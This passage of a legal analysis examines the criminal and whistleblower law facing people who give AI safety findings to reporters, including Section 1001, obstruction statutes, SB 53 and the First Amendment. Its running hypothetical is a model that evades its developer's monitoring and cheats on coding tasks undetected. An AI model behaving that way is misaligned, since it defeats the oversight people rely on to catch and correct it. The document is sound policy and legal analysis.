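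The Wolfe case shows that prosecutors can convict a press source for lying about unclassified information without charging the disclosure itself. It is weaker evidence that they would pursue a safety source with no connection to classified material. The FBI questioned Wolfe because someone had leaked secrets and he was in charge of guarding them. An evaluator whose agency also handles classified tests could be questioned for similar reasons. An ordinary engineer is less likely to be questioned unless the developer reports a suspected theft.

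### False-statement cases in 2025 and 2026

None of the false-statement charges reported in 2025 and 2026 appears to concern non-classified AI safety information given to the press. The case with the closest facts is that of John Rogers, a former senior adviser at the Federal Reserve. In 2020, investigators from the Fed's inspector general asked Rogers whether he had ever shared restricted Fed information outside the institution, and he replied, "Never." In February 2026, a jury acquitted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage but convicted him of lying to the investigators, as The Straits Times' *Ex-Fed adviser gets 3 years in prison in China secrets case* reports.

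Judge Dabney Friedrich sentenced Rogers to 38 months, far more than Wolfe received. But prosecutors said Rogers had passed the information to Chinese intelligence operatives in return for money and university posts, and had lied again at trial, according to the Justice Department's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison*. A press source would therefore have a good argument for a much shorter sentence. The case also shows that lying to investigators outside the FBI can be a crime. The evaluator would commit the same offence by lying to the Commerce Department's inspector general.

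In September 2025, prosecutors charged the former FBI director James Comey with making a false statement to a Senate committee five years earlier, when he denied having authorised leaks to the news media, and with obstructing the committee's work. Comey denied wrongdoing. His lawyers argued, among other things, that the senator's question had been too ambiguous for the answer to be false. The case ended before any court considered whether he had lied.

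Judge Cameron Currie dismissed the case against Comey in November 2025 after finding that the attorney general had unlawfully appointed Lindsey Halligan, a former personal lawyer to Trump and the only prosecutor who had presented the case to the grand jury. The government calls the problem at most a "paperwork mistake" that the attorney general later fixed, according to Law&Crime's *Comey catches DOJ saying one thing to bury Jack Smith's report*. At the appeal hearing on 15 September 2026, two of the three judges seemed to agree that the appointment doomed the case, according to *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* (Foretek, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Comey has also faced Espionage Act charges since October 2026 in a separate case.

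Prosecutors have also used the offence in disputes unrelated to leaks. In October 2026 they charged two former FBI officials, Bradley Benavides and Nikki Floris, with lying to a House committee in 2023 about investigations into Hunter Biden. A month later a federal judge called the case an abuse of power, according to *DC Judge Blasts DOJ's 'Unprecedented' Ex-FBI Officials Case* (Konnath, 2026). A source whose disclosure has embarrassed the government may fear that a hostile prosecutor could find something to call false in almost any long interview.

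### Staying silent and lying to an employer

Saying nothing would have been much safer for the engineer than act E. Refusing to answer an FBI agent's questions in a voluntary interview is not a crime. Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device", but courts require that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the concealment convictions of an official who had left out facts when asking for ethics advice, because he had no such duty.

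The engineer is safer refusing aloud than staying silent, though. In *Salinas v. Texas* (2013), a murder suspect voluntarily answered most of the police's questions but fell silent when they asked about a shotgun. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use that silence against him because he had not expressly claimed his right against self-incrimination. The engineer can avoid most of this problem by saying "I won't answer without a lawyer" and then stopping, but not by answering the easy questions and going quiet on the hard ones.

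The evaluator has less freedom to stay silent, because a federal agency can order its employees to answer questions about their work and dismiss them if they refuse. The agency must first assure them that prosecutors will not use the answers against them, but they can still be prosecuted for lying.

Lying to a private employer is not in itself a federal crime, because a company's internal inquiry is not normally a federal matter. But the lie can be a crime if the employer passes it on to the government. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), an employee of a defence contractor gave false answers on a security form, which his employer sent to the Defense Department. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction under § 1001, holding that prosecutors did not have to prove he knew a federal agency was involved. An engineer who lies on a clearance form, or in a report that the developer must send to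 a federal agency, could face the same charge.

| What the engineer does | When company investigators ask | When FBI agents ask |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | Not a crime, but the company can usually dismiss them | Not a crime |
| Gives a true but incomplete answer | Usually not a crime | Usually not a crime, but a jury may disagree about whether it was true |
| Falsely denies the disclosure | Usually not a crime, unless the aim is to mislead federal investigators | Probably a crime under § 1001 |
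| Deletes messages | A crime if the aim is to obstruct a federal investigation | A crime if the aim is to obstruct a federal investigation |

### When lying to the company becomes obstruction

Company investigators and federal agents often look into the same leak. The company's lawyers represent the company, not an engineer they interview, so the company can give prosecutors the interview notes. An engineer who lies to those lawyers in order to mislead the government through them could be guilty of obstruction, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

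The leading example is the case of Sanjay Kumar, chief executive of the software company Computer Associates. The company had hired an outside law firm to review its accounts during a federal investigation of them. Prosecutors alleged that Kumar and other executives lied to the firm's lawyers, knowing the lawyers would repeat the lies to the government. They charged Kumar under 18 U.S.C. § 1512(c)(2), which punishes anyone who corruptly obstructs an "official proceeding". A federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the charge in 2006. Kumar pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 12 years in prison, mainly for a large accounting fraud.

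The Supreme Court narrowed that provision in *Fischer v. United States* (2024), a case about the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. It held that prosecutors must prove the defendant impaired, or tried to impair, the availability or integrity of records, documents, objects or other things used in an official proceeding. A general effort to frustrate an investigation is no longer enough. The theory against Kumar may survive, because a false story meant to reach a grand jury arguably corrupts the grand jury's evidence.

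The engineer has other good defences to this charge. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Ermoian* (2013) that an FBI investigation is not itself an official proceeding, so prosecutors in California would need to identify a proceeding, such as a grand jury, that the engineer could foresee. The lie must also be closely connected to that proceeding. In *United States v. Aguilar* (1995), which involved an older obstruction law, the Supreme Court held that a judge could not be convicted for lying to FBI agents because prosecutors had not shown he knew the agents would repeat the lie to a grand jury. An engineer's lie to a manager is even further removed from a grand jury than the lie in *Aguilar*.

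Section 1512(b)(3), which *Fischer* did not address, is a better fit for prosecutors. It forbids misleading another person in order to keep information about a possible federal crime from federal law enforcement, and it does not require an official proceeding. In *Fowler v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court required a reasonable likelihood that someone would otherwise have given relevant information to a federal officer.

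Timing therefore matters a great deal. An engineer who tells a manager "it wasn't me" on the morning the story appears is probably just trying to keep a job. The same denial is much riskier legally if the engineer makes it a month later, after the company's lawyers have said they are sharing their findings with the FBI. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the engineer wanted to keep the truth from federal agents, not only from the manager.

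### When deleting messages becomes a crime

A source who panics may be more likely to delete messages than to lie. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1519, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, destroying or concealing a record with the intent to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The law also covers destruction "in contemplation of" an investigation that has not yet begun.

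David Kernell, a student in Tennessee, broke into Sarah Palin's email account during the 2008 presidential campaign. He posted online that he feared an FBI investigation, then deleted files and cleared his browser's records before agents had contacted him. A jury convicted him of a misdemeanour for the break-in and a felony for the deletions. The Sixth Circuit upheld the felony conviction in 2012.

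Whether deleting messages counts as obstruction depends on why the source deleted them. An engineer who has always set Signal to erase messages after a week has an innocent explanation, because many people do this for privacy, but one who turns the setting on after learning that the FBI has called the office does not. The difficult case is an engineer who deletes a conversation with a reporter on the day the story appears, fearing dismissal but giving no thought to the police. That engineer lacks the required intent but may have trouble convincing a jury, particularly after searching online for the penalties for leaking.

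As with § 1001, prosecutors do not have to prove that the disclosure was illegal. Even if it was lawful, deleting the messages about it could carry a maximum sentence twice that for trade secret theft.

### How investigators identify a source

Investigators usually begin with the people who had access to the information. A developer can search its own systems without a warrant and give the results to the FBI. Its logs may show who opened, printed or downloaded a memo, and the story helps narrow the search if it quotes the memo or repeats an error found in only one draft. Act A leaves fewer traces than act B, but if only five people knew of a finding, investigators have a short list either way.

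They then look for contact between those people and the reporter. In the case against the CIA contractor Ian Brinksman, the FBI used phone records, badge swipes and emails along with the access logs, according to The Straits Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend’s Substack* (2026). Phone companies' records show who called whom and for how long, but not what they said. But someone who called a reporter for ten minutes just after opening the memo would have a hard time explaining it.

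Encrypted apps protect messages as they travel between phones, but not from someone who has unlocked one of the phones. Prosecutors in the case of the contractor Aurelio Perez-Lugones quote a message, allegedly sent through an encrypted app, in which he told a reporter he was "going quiet for a bit" (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026, *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter*). Agents generally need a warrant to search a phone without its owner's consent, and an engineer can refuse consent without committing a crime. But a private employer can dismiss an engineer who refuses to unlock a phone. The reporter's phone may also contain the same conversation.

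Prosecutors can now seek reporters' records more easily than under President Biden. His attorney general, Merrick Garland, barred them from seizing such records in most circumstances, but Garland's successor, Pam Bondi, reversed that policy in April 2025. She was concerned about leaks of sensitive unclassified information as well as classified information. The new rules still describe subpoenas and searches of journalists as a last resort. Prosecutors need senior approval, must show that the information is essential, and must first make reasonable attempts to get it elsewhere.

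On 14 January 2026, FBI agents investigating Perez-Lugones searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter who had written about cultivating hundreds of sources in the federal workforce. They took a phone, two laptops, a recorder, a portable hard drive and a smartwatch, according to The Independent's *Pentagon contractor indicted in leak case*. A magistrate judge temporarily barred the government from examining the devices. The *Post* said investigators had told Natanson she was not a target (Sullivan, 2026, *US accuses contractor of illegally sharing classified information with reporter*). The search put her other sources at risk, including any who had given her only non-classified information.

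Searching a journalist's materials would be harder to justify over a developer's safety memo than over classified information. The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 generally forbids searches for a journalist's work materials. It makes an exception when investigators suspect the journalist of a crime, but normally not if the only suspected crime is receiving or possessing the materials. Congress lifted that limit for national defense information and classified information, but not for trade secrets. Prosecutors could still subpoena the reporter or ask the phone company for records.

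In July 2026, after *The New York Times* reported security concerns about Trump's Qatari jet, the Justice Department ordered several reporters to testify before a grand jury about their sources. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the reporters "material witnesses". An armed FBI agent served one of them, Eric Schmitt, in his driveway at about 9 p.m. Investigators also asked phone companies for the reporters' call and text logs and sought to search White House officials' phones, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times national security reporter subpoenaed by DOJ* (2026).

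The department withdrew the subpoenas on 23 July, after Judge Arun Subramanian told its lawyers that subpoenas are "the last step" in an investigation, not the first. It may issue them again after taking other steps. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Leak hunting with legal orders* (2026) reports that the lawyers also withdrew demands for the phone records of two reporters' spouses and one reporter's mother, saying they had included the relatives by mistake. The Tracker counted 15 subpoenas and other legal orders to journalists or news outlets in the first 18 months of Trump's second term, more than in either of the previous two administrations. Nearly all came from leak investigations.

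A department spokesperson said the targets were people leaking classified information, but the subpoenas to the *Times* referred only to an alleged violation of federal criminal law. A prosecutor investigating trade secret theft or an official's disclosure under § 1905 could use the same words.

A reporter's promise to protect a source has limited legal force in federal court. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying before a grand jury, and Congress has never passed a law to protect them. Some reporters still refuse to name their sources. Catherine Herridge said in July 2026 that she had begun paying $800 a day for refusing. California's constitution prevents courts from holding reporters in contempt for protecting a source, which would help an engineer facing state charges but not federal ones.

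### When a developer's own safety claims are a crime

Section 1001 applies to companies too. If CAISI asks the developer whether its model has ever evaded its monitoring software, and a manager who has read the engineer's memo says no, that answer could be the same offence as the engineer's denial to the FBI. This is so even though the testing was voluntary, because the law covers any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The company could also be liable, because federal law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit.

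Most disappointing safety claims would not amount to a false-statement offence. "We believe the model is safe" is an opinion, which is hard to prove false unless the speaker did not hold it. A developer that never mentions the memo has probably not committed the offence either, unless a law or binding requirement obliged it to disclose the finding. The prosecutor would also have to show that someone at the company knew the statement was false. The engineer's memo could matter most as evidence of that knowledge, especially if it had reached the manager who spoke to CAISI.

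The 2021 case against Boeing is a useful comparison. The Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States because two of its technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The software had played a part in two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement. But a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the only pilot charged, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against the company at the department's request. The regulator had to approve pilot training for the plane, so prosecutors could easily say what the deception had influenced. CAISI does not license models, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the lie could have changed its assessment. That should be enough for materiality, but the case would be less dramatic.

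A false claim made only to the public is not a federal false statement, although it could be fraud if the developer used it to get money from investors or customers. California has gone further with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

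Breaking these rules is not a crime, but the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes many of the failures that a source might reveal. It covers only the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving one of several listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. If the developer announced that its monitoring had caught every attempt by the model to escape control, the engineer's memo might show that the developer had broken the law. If the memo showed only that the monitoring sometimes missed the model cheating on programming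 tasks, a false announcement that it had caught all such cheating would probably fall outside the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

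## When US whistleblower and free-speech law protects a source

If the engineer's memo shows that the developer broke the law, several American statutes protect the engineer for reporting the violation, but few protect the engineer for giving the memo to a newspaper. Most whistleblower laws list the people an employee may tell, such as managers, regulators and members of Congress, and the list rarely includes journalists. Most federal employees have a broader right to disclose, so the government evaluator can be better protected than the engineer.

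Every law in this table offers retaliation protection, not immunity from prosecution.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Can they tell the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of publicly traded companies and their contractors | Several kinds of fraud, and securities violations | No |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities violations | No |
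| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 11(c) | Private-sector employees | Unsafe or unhealthy working conditions | Yes, according to one federal court and the agency that enforces it |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees below supervisor | Pay and working conditions, when staff act together | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers' staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from catastrophic risk, and violations of SB 53 | No |
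| New York Labor Law § 740 | Employees and many independent contractors | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not yet law) | Employees and independent contractors of AI companies | Violations of federal law, some dangers, and security lapses | No |
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civil servants | Violations of law, serious mismanagement, and substantial and specific dangers | Yes, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy |

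### The Boeing auditors and the limits of securities law

In January 2007, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann joined a Boeing team that audited the computer controls behind the company's financial reporting. They came to believe that managers were pressing auditors to pass weak controls, and complained internally for months. A reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* then contacted them. Neumann spoke to her at his home and later sent her the text of a manager's email. Tides, after a poor performance review, forwarded her work emails and internal documents. Boeing monitored both men's computers, identified them as sources and dismissed them that autumn.

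The auditors sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *Tides v. The Boeing Co* (2011). Judge Barry Silverman held that the Act's main whistleblower provision covers reports to only three kinds of recipient: a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, Congress, and a supervisor or someone else at the company with power to deal with the misconduct.

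The auditors had pointed out that the Act also protects an employee who "cause[s] information to be provided" to those recipients, and a newspaper story might bring information to them. Silverman replied that this reading would cover almost any disclosure to anyone. The court did not decide whether a neighbouring provision, on helping with legal proceedings, might protect some disclosures to the media, because the auditors had not raised that argument in the lower court.

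The decision binds federal trial courts in California. It also gives the engineer little reason to think that talking (act A) would protect their job better than handing over the memo (act B), because Neumann, who mostly talked, and Tides, who mostly sent documents, lost on the same ground. An engineer who went to a regulator instead would still have to reasonably suspect a type of fraud or securities violation that the Act covers. A model's ability to evade its monitor is not fraud, although lying to investors about that ability might be.

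The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers larger remedies, including double back pay, but to fewer people. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC, and the company dismissed him. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. The ruling struck down an SEC rule that had extended the protection to internal reports, according to Covington's *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018).

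If telling one's own managers is not enough to meet the definition, telling a reporter clearly isn't either. An engineer who reported to the SEC first would meet it, but a later conversation with a reporter would still not be protected.

### Working conditions and public dangers

Workplace-safety law gives more protection to employees who talk to the press. In April 1981 a newspaper reporter visited a University of Kansas dormitory that the builder R.D. Andersen was renovating, to check reports that trucks were spreading asbestos dust. Ronald Fent, who worked for the builder, talked to the reporter and agreed to be named. The story appeared the next day, and the company fired Fent the day after that.

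The Secretary of Labor sued on Fent's behalf under section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which protects employees who file complaints or cause anyone to start proceedings under the Act. In *Donovan v. R.D. Andersen Construction Co.* (1982), Judge Rogers refused to dismiss the case. He reasoned that a news story could lead to official proceedings, and that the Act's purpose called for a broad reading. Silverman later rejected a similar argument in the Boeing case. The outcomes differ mainly because section 11(c), unlike the statute in that case, has no closed list of recipients.

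A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates these complaints, has adopted it. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act* lists talking to the news media about an unsafe workplace as a protected activity. The remedy is weak, though, because employees have only 30 days after the retaliation to complain and cannot bring their own suit if the Labor Department decides not to sue.

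The subject matter is a bigger problem for the engineer. A federal regulation that Rogers quoted protects complaints to other agencies about workplace conditions, but not about public safety in general. A model that might help someone attack a power grid is a public danger, whereas one that controlled laboratory equipment and had nearly injured a technician would be a workplace danger.

The engineer might have a better argument if the developer's customers used the model in their factories. OSHA's guidance also covers employees who raise concerns about hazards to another company's workers, and gives the example of a toxicologist at a chemical manufacturer who objects that a hazardous product's label lacks required information. An engineer who warned that a model could override a factory's safety controls would be in a similar position, but no court appears to have considered such a claim.

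The National Labor Relations Act has a similar limit. It generally protects staff who go to the press together about their pay and conditions. But in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Engineers who criticise a model without connecting the criticism to their own working conditions would be in a similar position.

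### What SB 53 and New York law add for AI staff

Whistleblower laws that require a suspected violation of law do not cover many AI dangers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint, among others, in a 2024 open letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

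California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Labor Code § 1107.1, as published by Counsel Stack, bars a developer of the most advanced models from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The section protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem, but not to the press.

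A "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the scope of this definition is unclear. It probably covers a member of the safety team but may not cover an engineer who came across the finding while doing other work. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of the bill covered more people, including contractors. Other employees can rely on an older California law, Labor Code § 1102.5, if they report a suspected violation of law to the government or to someone at the company with authority over them.

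Suppose the engineer is a covered employee. The model evaded its monitor in an internal test, and whether that amounts to a danger from a catastrophic risk depends on what the model could do once unmonitored. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's monitoring, unless this happened in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour (*California Code, Labor Code*, § 1107). The engineer could still report the test, because the law protects reports of danger as well as incidents, but the exclusion would make it harder to show that something serious had already happened.

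SB 53 also requires large developers to run a channel for anonymous internal reports, give each person who files a report monthly updates, and give officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Developers may not use contracts to stop covered employees from making the protected disclosures, but they may still use them to stop those employees from talking to journalists.

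New York's RAISE Act adds no employee protection. An early draft protected whistleblowers, but lawmakers removed that part before passing the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Staff in New York must therefore rely on the state's general whistleblower law, Labor Law § 740. It is broader than SB 53 in one respect, since employees can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law, and no matter how few people the danger threatens. But they must report it to a supervisor or a public body, not a newspaper.

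### The federal AI whistleblower bill

Congress is considering a national law to protect AI whistleblowers, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

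The bill covers reports of security lapses that might let foreign entities acquire AI technology, and violations of federal law in developing or using AI. It also covers reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer could report to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act. An engineer who won a retaliation case could get the job back with double back pay. The developer could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected disclosure.

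Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but want several changes. They object to the words "failure to appropriately respond" because a developer could cite any response, however cosmetic, to argue that the engineer had no protection. They also warn that the bill leaves out researchers at independent organisations that test a developer's models, since the developer does not employ them.

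Gitau and colleagues found nothing in the bill about disclosures to the press or public. They propose protecting these disclosures in three situations: when earlier reports have not led to adequate action within a reasonable time, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the employee reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation or concealment of evidence. The protection would not cover classified information. They describe a right for employees to go directly to the public as unprecedented in the United States. Such a right would be new for most private employees, but federal employees have had one for decades, and Fent's case suggests that workers facing a hazard at work may have one too.

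Other federal bills could affect the California protections. The discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* included a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would also have replaced state laws on frontier safety, including California's, with federal rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the three leading federal bills on advanced AI left stronger state laws in place. Congress has not passed any of them.

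### The air marshal who told a reporter

Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal, one of the armed officers who fly undercover to stop hijackings. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed marshals about a possible hijacking plot. Days later it texted them that it was cancelling overnight missions to save money on hotels. The message was not classified, according to FIRE, a free-speech organisation, and the agency had sent it to ordinary mobile phones.

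MacLean thought the cancellations were dangerous and illegal. He complained to a supervisor, who said "nothing could be done", and then to the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General. When that failed, he told an MSNBC reporter. Members of Congress criticised the plan after the story appeared, and the TSA put the marshals back on the flights within 24 hours, according to Proskauer's *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015).

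The TSA did not identify MacLean as the source of the leaked plan until about three years later. It then dismissed him for disclosing "sensitive security information", a label for unclassified material that could endanger transport if made public. The text message had no such label when MacLean received it. The government added the label retroactively, according to the Rutherford Institute's *US Supreme Court Rejects Government Effort*.

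The Whistleblower Protection Act protects "any disclosure" that a federal employee reasonably believes is evidence of certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, whoever receives it, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". The TSA's regulations prohibited disclosing sensitive security information, so the board that hears federal employees' appeals ruled against MacLean. A federal appeals court disagreed, and in January 2015 the Supreme Court sided with MacLean 7–2.

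SCOTUSblog's *Justices adopt broad view of whistleblower protections in air marshal dispute* (2015) explains that Chief Justice John Roberts read "law" in the exception to mean a statute, not an agency's regulation. He reasoned that Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same section, so it presumably meant something narrower by "law" alone. He added that if regulations counted, an agency could defeat the Act by writing a rule against embarrassing disclosures. Roberts also rejected the government's argument that a statute had prohibited the disclosure, because the statute told the TSA to write regulations about secrecy but left the agency to decide what to keep secret.

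Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy. She argued that Congress itself had prohibited the disclosure by ordering the TSA to forbid the release of information that would harm transport security.

Under *MacLean*, CAISI's parent agency cannot remove whistleblower protection just by marking a memo as controlled unclassified information or by writing an internal rule against talking to the press. If the evaluator reasonably believed that the finding showed a substantial and specific danger to public safety, firing them for telling a reporter could be illegal.

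But § 1905, the criminal law on officials who reveal companies' information, is a statute, and the appeals court that ruled for MacLean treated it as an example of a law that specifically prohibits disclosure. An evaluator who names the developer and describes its model's flaw therefore risks prosecution and may also lose whistleblower protection. The evaluator would have a much stronger claim to protection after telling the reporter that CAISI's managers suppressed a warning, without revealing any company's information.

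The classified-information exception applies only when an executive order requires secrecy "in the interest of national defense or the conduct of foreign affairs". If an agency classified evaluation results a week after an evaluator discussed them with a reporter, the evaluator could argue that no order required secrecy at the time. In Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean, the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had disclosed a text message that the government labelled sensitive only afterwards. But that case concerned the separate exception for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and the Court did not decide whether the timing of the label mattered.

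The Act does not cover employees of intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. Employees of federal contractors have separate protection under 41 U.S.C. § 4712, which protects disclosures to a list of recipients that does not include the press. A civil servant and a contractor's employee running the same test for CAISI could therefore have different rights.

Even a successful claim can take years. The TSA dismissed MacLean in 2006, and the 2015 ruling did not itself reinstate him, but it let him continue seeking protection, the AP reported.

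### Why retaliation protection is no defence to a charge

The government never charged MacLean with a crime. If it had, the Whistleblower Protection Act would not have given him a defence, because it restricts agencies' employment actions, such as dismissals, demotions and transfers. Whistleblower laws for private employees work the same way. The trade secret immunity in § 1833(b) covers criminal liability, but not for disclosures to the press.

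The evaluator could argue that whistleblower law makes the disclosure "authorized by law", so § 1905 doesn't prohibit it. This argument is nearly circular, because § 1905 probably takes the disclosure outside the Whistleblower Protection Act.

An employee can also lose protection by committing a crime. Sarbanes-Oxley covers only a "lawful act" by the employee, so a developer could argue that an engineer who broke California's computer crime law to get a document had no protection even when giving it to a regulator.

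A retaliation claim can help a prosecutor. To win under Sarbanes-Oxley, employees must show that they made a protected disclosure and that the employer knew or suspected it. An engineer who states this in a sworn complaint has admitted making the disclosure. Before filing, a lawyer would usually want to know whether prosecutors are interested, but the 30-day deadline under section 11(c) leaves little time to find out.

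Retaliation can be a crime, but not usually when the employee went only to the press. 18 U.S.C. § 1513(e), added by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, makes it a crime to deliberately harm someone, including by firing them, in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal crime. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison. The employee does not have to work for a public company, and the crime they report does not have to be fraud.

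If the engineer tells the FBI that a manager lied to CAISI about the monitoring failure, and an executive dismisses the engineer for that report, the executive may have committed a crime under § 1513(e). The statute would not apply if the engineer told only a reporter. If the engineer told both, the prosecutor would have to prove that the executive was retaliating for the report to the FBI, and the executive would naturally say that the newspaper story was the reason for the dismissal.

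Gitau and colleagues point out that reports to members of Congress fall outside § 1513(e). Reports to CAISI's scientists probably do too, because "law enforcement officer" means a federal official with power to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute crimes. California also makes it a misdemeanour to violate § 1102.5, its general whistleblower law, with up to a year in jail for an individual. That does not help a press source either, because § 1102.5 does not protect disclosures to journalists.

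### Whether the First Amendment protects the source

Without a statute to rely on, a source facing prosecution would turn to the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech or of the press. The Supreme Court has often protected people who publish secrets. The argument for extending that protection to the person who supplied them has five premises:

1. Prosecuting someone for telling a reporter about a danger punishes speech.
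2. The speech is true and concerns a matter of public importance.
3. The First Amendment protects such speech even when somebody broke the law to obtain the information.
4. A person who promised to keep the information secret does not lose that protection.
5. The government has no interest strong enough to justify the punishment.

**Punishing speech.** This premise holds best for act A, where the engineer only talks, and less well when the charge concerns how the source got the material. In *Branzburg v. Hayes*, the 1972 case on reporters' testimony, the Supreme Court remarked that neither reporters nor their sources are immune from conviction for stealing documents or private wiretapping, however newsworthy the results. A charge of hidden recording or computer misuse would therefore be hard to defeat on free-speech grounds. A charge under § 1905 or § 1832 for communicating information is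 easier to challenge on those grounds, because communicating it is the alleged crime.

**Public importance.** News that a widely used model can evade its monitoring software is clearly of public importance, but the training method in act C may not be. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a judge could stop a man from posting DVD-decryption code online if the code contained a trade secret. The justices accepted that the code was speech but did not think its technical details contributed to a public debate. An engineer who disclosed the training method would have to show that readers needed its details to understand the danger.

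**Unlawfully obtained information.** The source's best precedent here is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). During a teachers' pay dispute in Pennsylvania, an unknown person intercepted a mobile phone call in which one union official talked to another about blowing off the front porches of school board members. The person left a tape in the mailbox of Jack Yocum, the head of a local taxpayers' group. Yocum gave it to the radio host Frederick Vopper, who played it on air. Federal wiretap law forbade both disclosures, but the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the First Amendment protected them.

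Yocum was not a journalist and passed a secret recording to the media much as a source would, so the ruling protects more than the press. But he had taken no part in the interception and had no obligation to the union. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the normal way to deter illegal conduct is to punish the person who commits it, which suggests prosecuting the source rather than the publisher. He expressly left open whether the same result would apply to trade secrets. Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, also stressed that the call had raised a threat of physical harm. Their reasoning might help an engineer who reveals a danger to life, but it narrows the precedent for everyone else.

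Most sources would probably lose because they promised secrecy. In *Boehner v. McDermott* (2007), a Florida couple recorded a phone call among Republican leaders and gave the tape to Jim McDermott, a Democratic congressman on the House ethics committee, who gave it to newspapers. Like Yocum, McDermott had not made the recording, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him 5–4 because, as a committee member, he had a duty to keep the tape confidential.

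In an earlier Supreme Court case, *Snepp v. United States* (1980), former CIA officer Frank Snepp had published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it to the agency for review, which he had promised to do. The government did not claim that the book revealed classified information. The Court still made Snepp hand over all his profits from it, reasoning that he had violated a position of trust.

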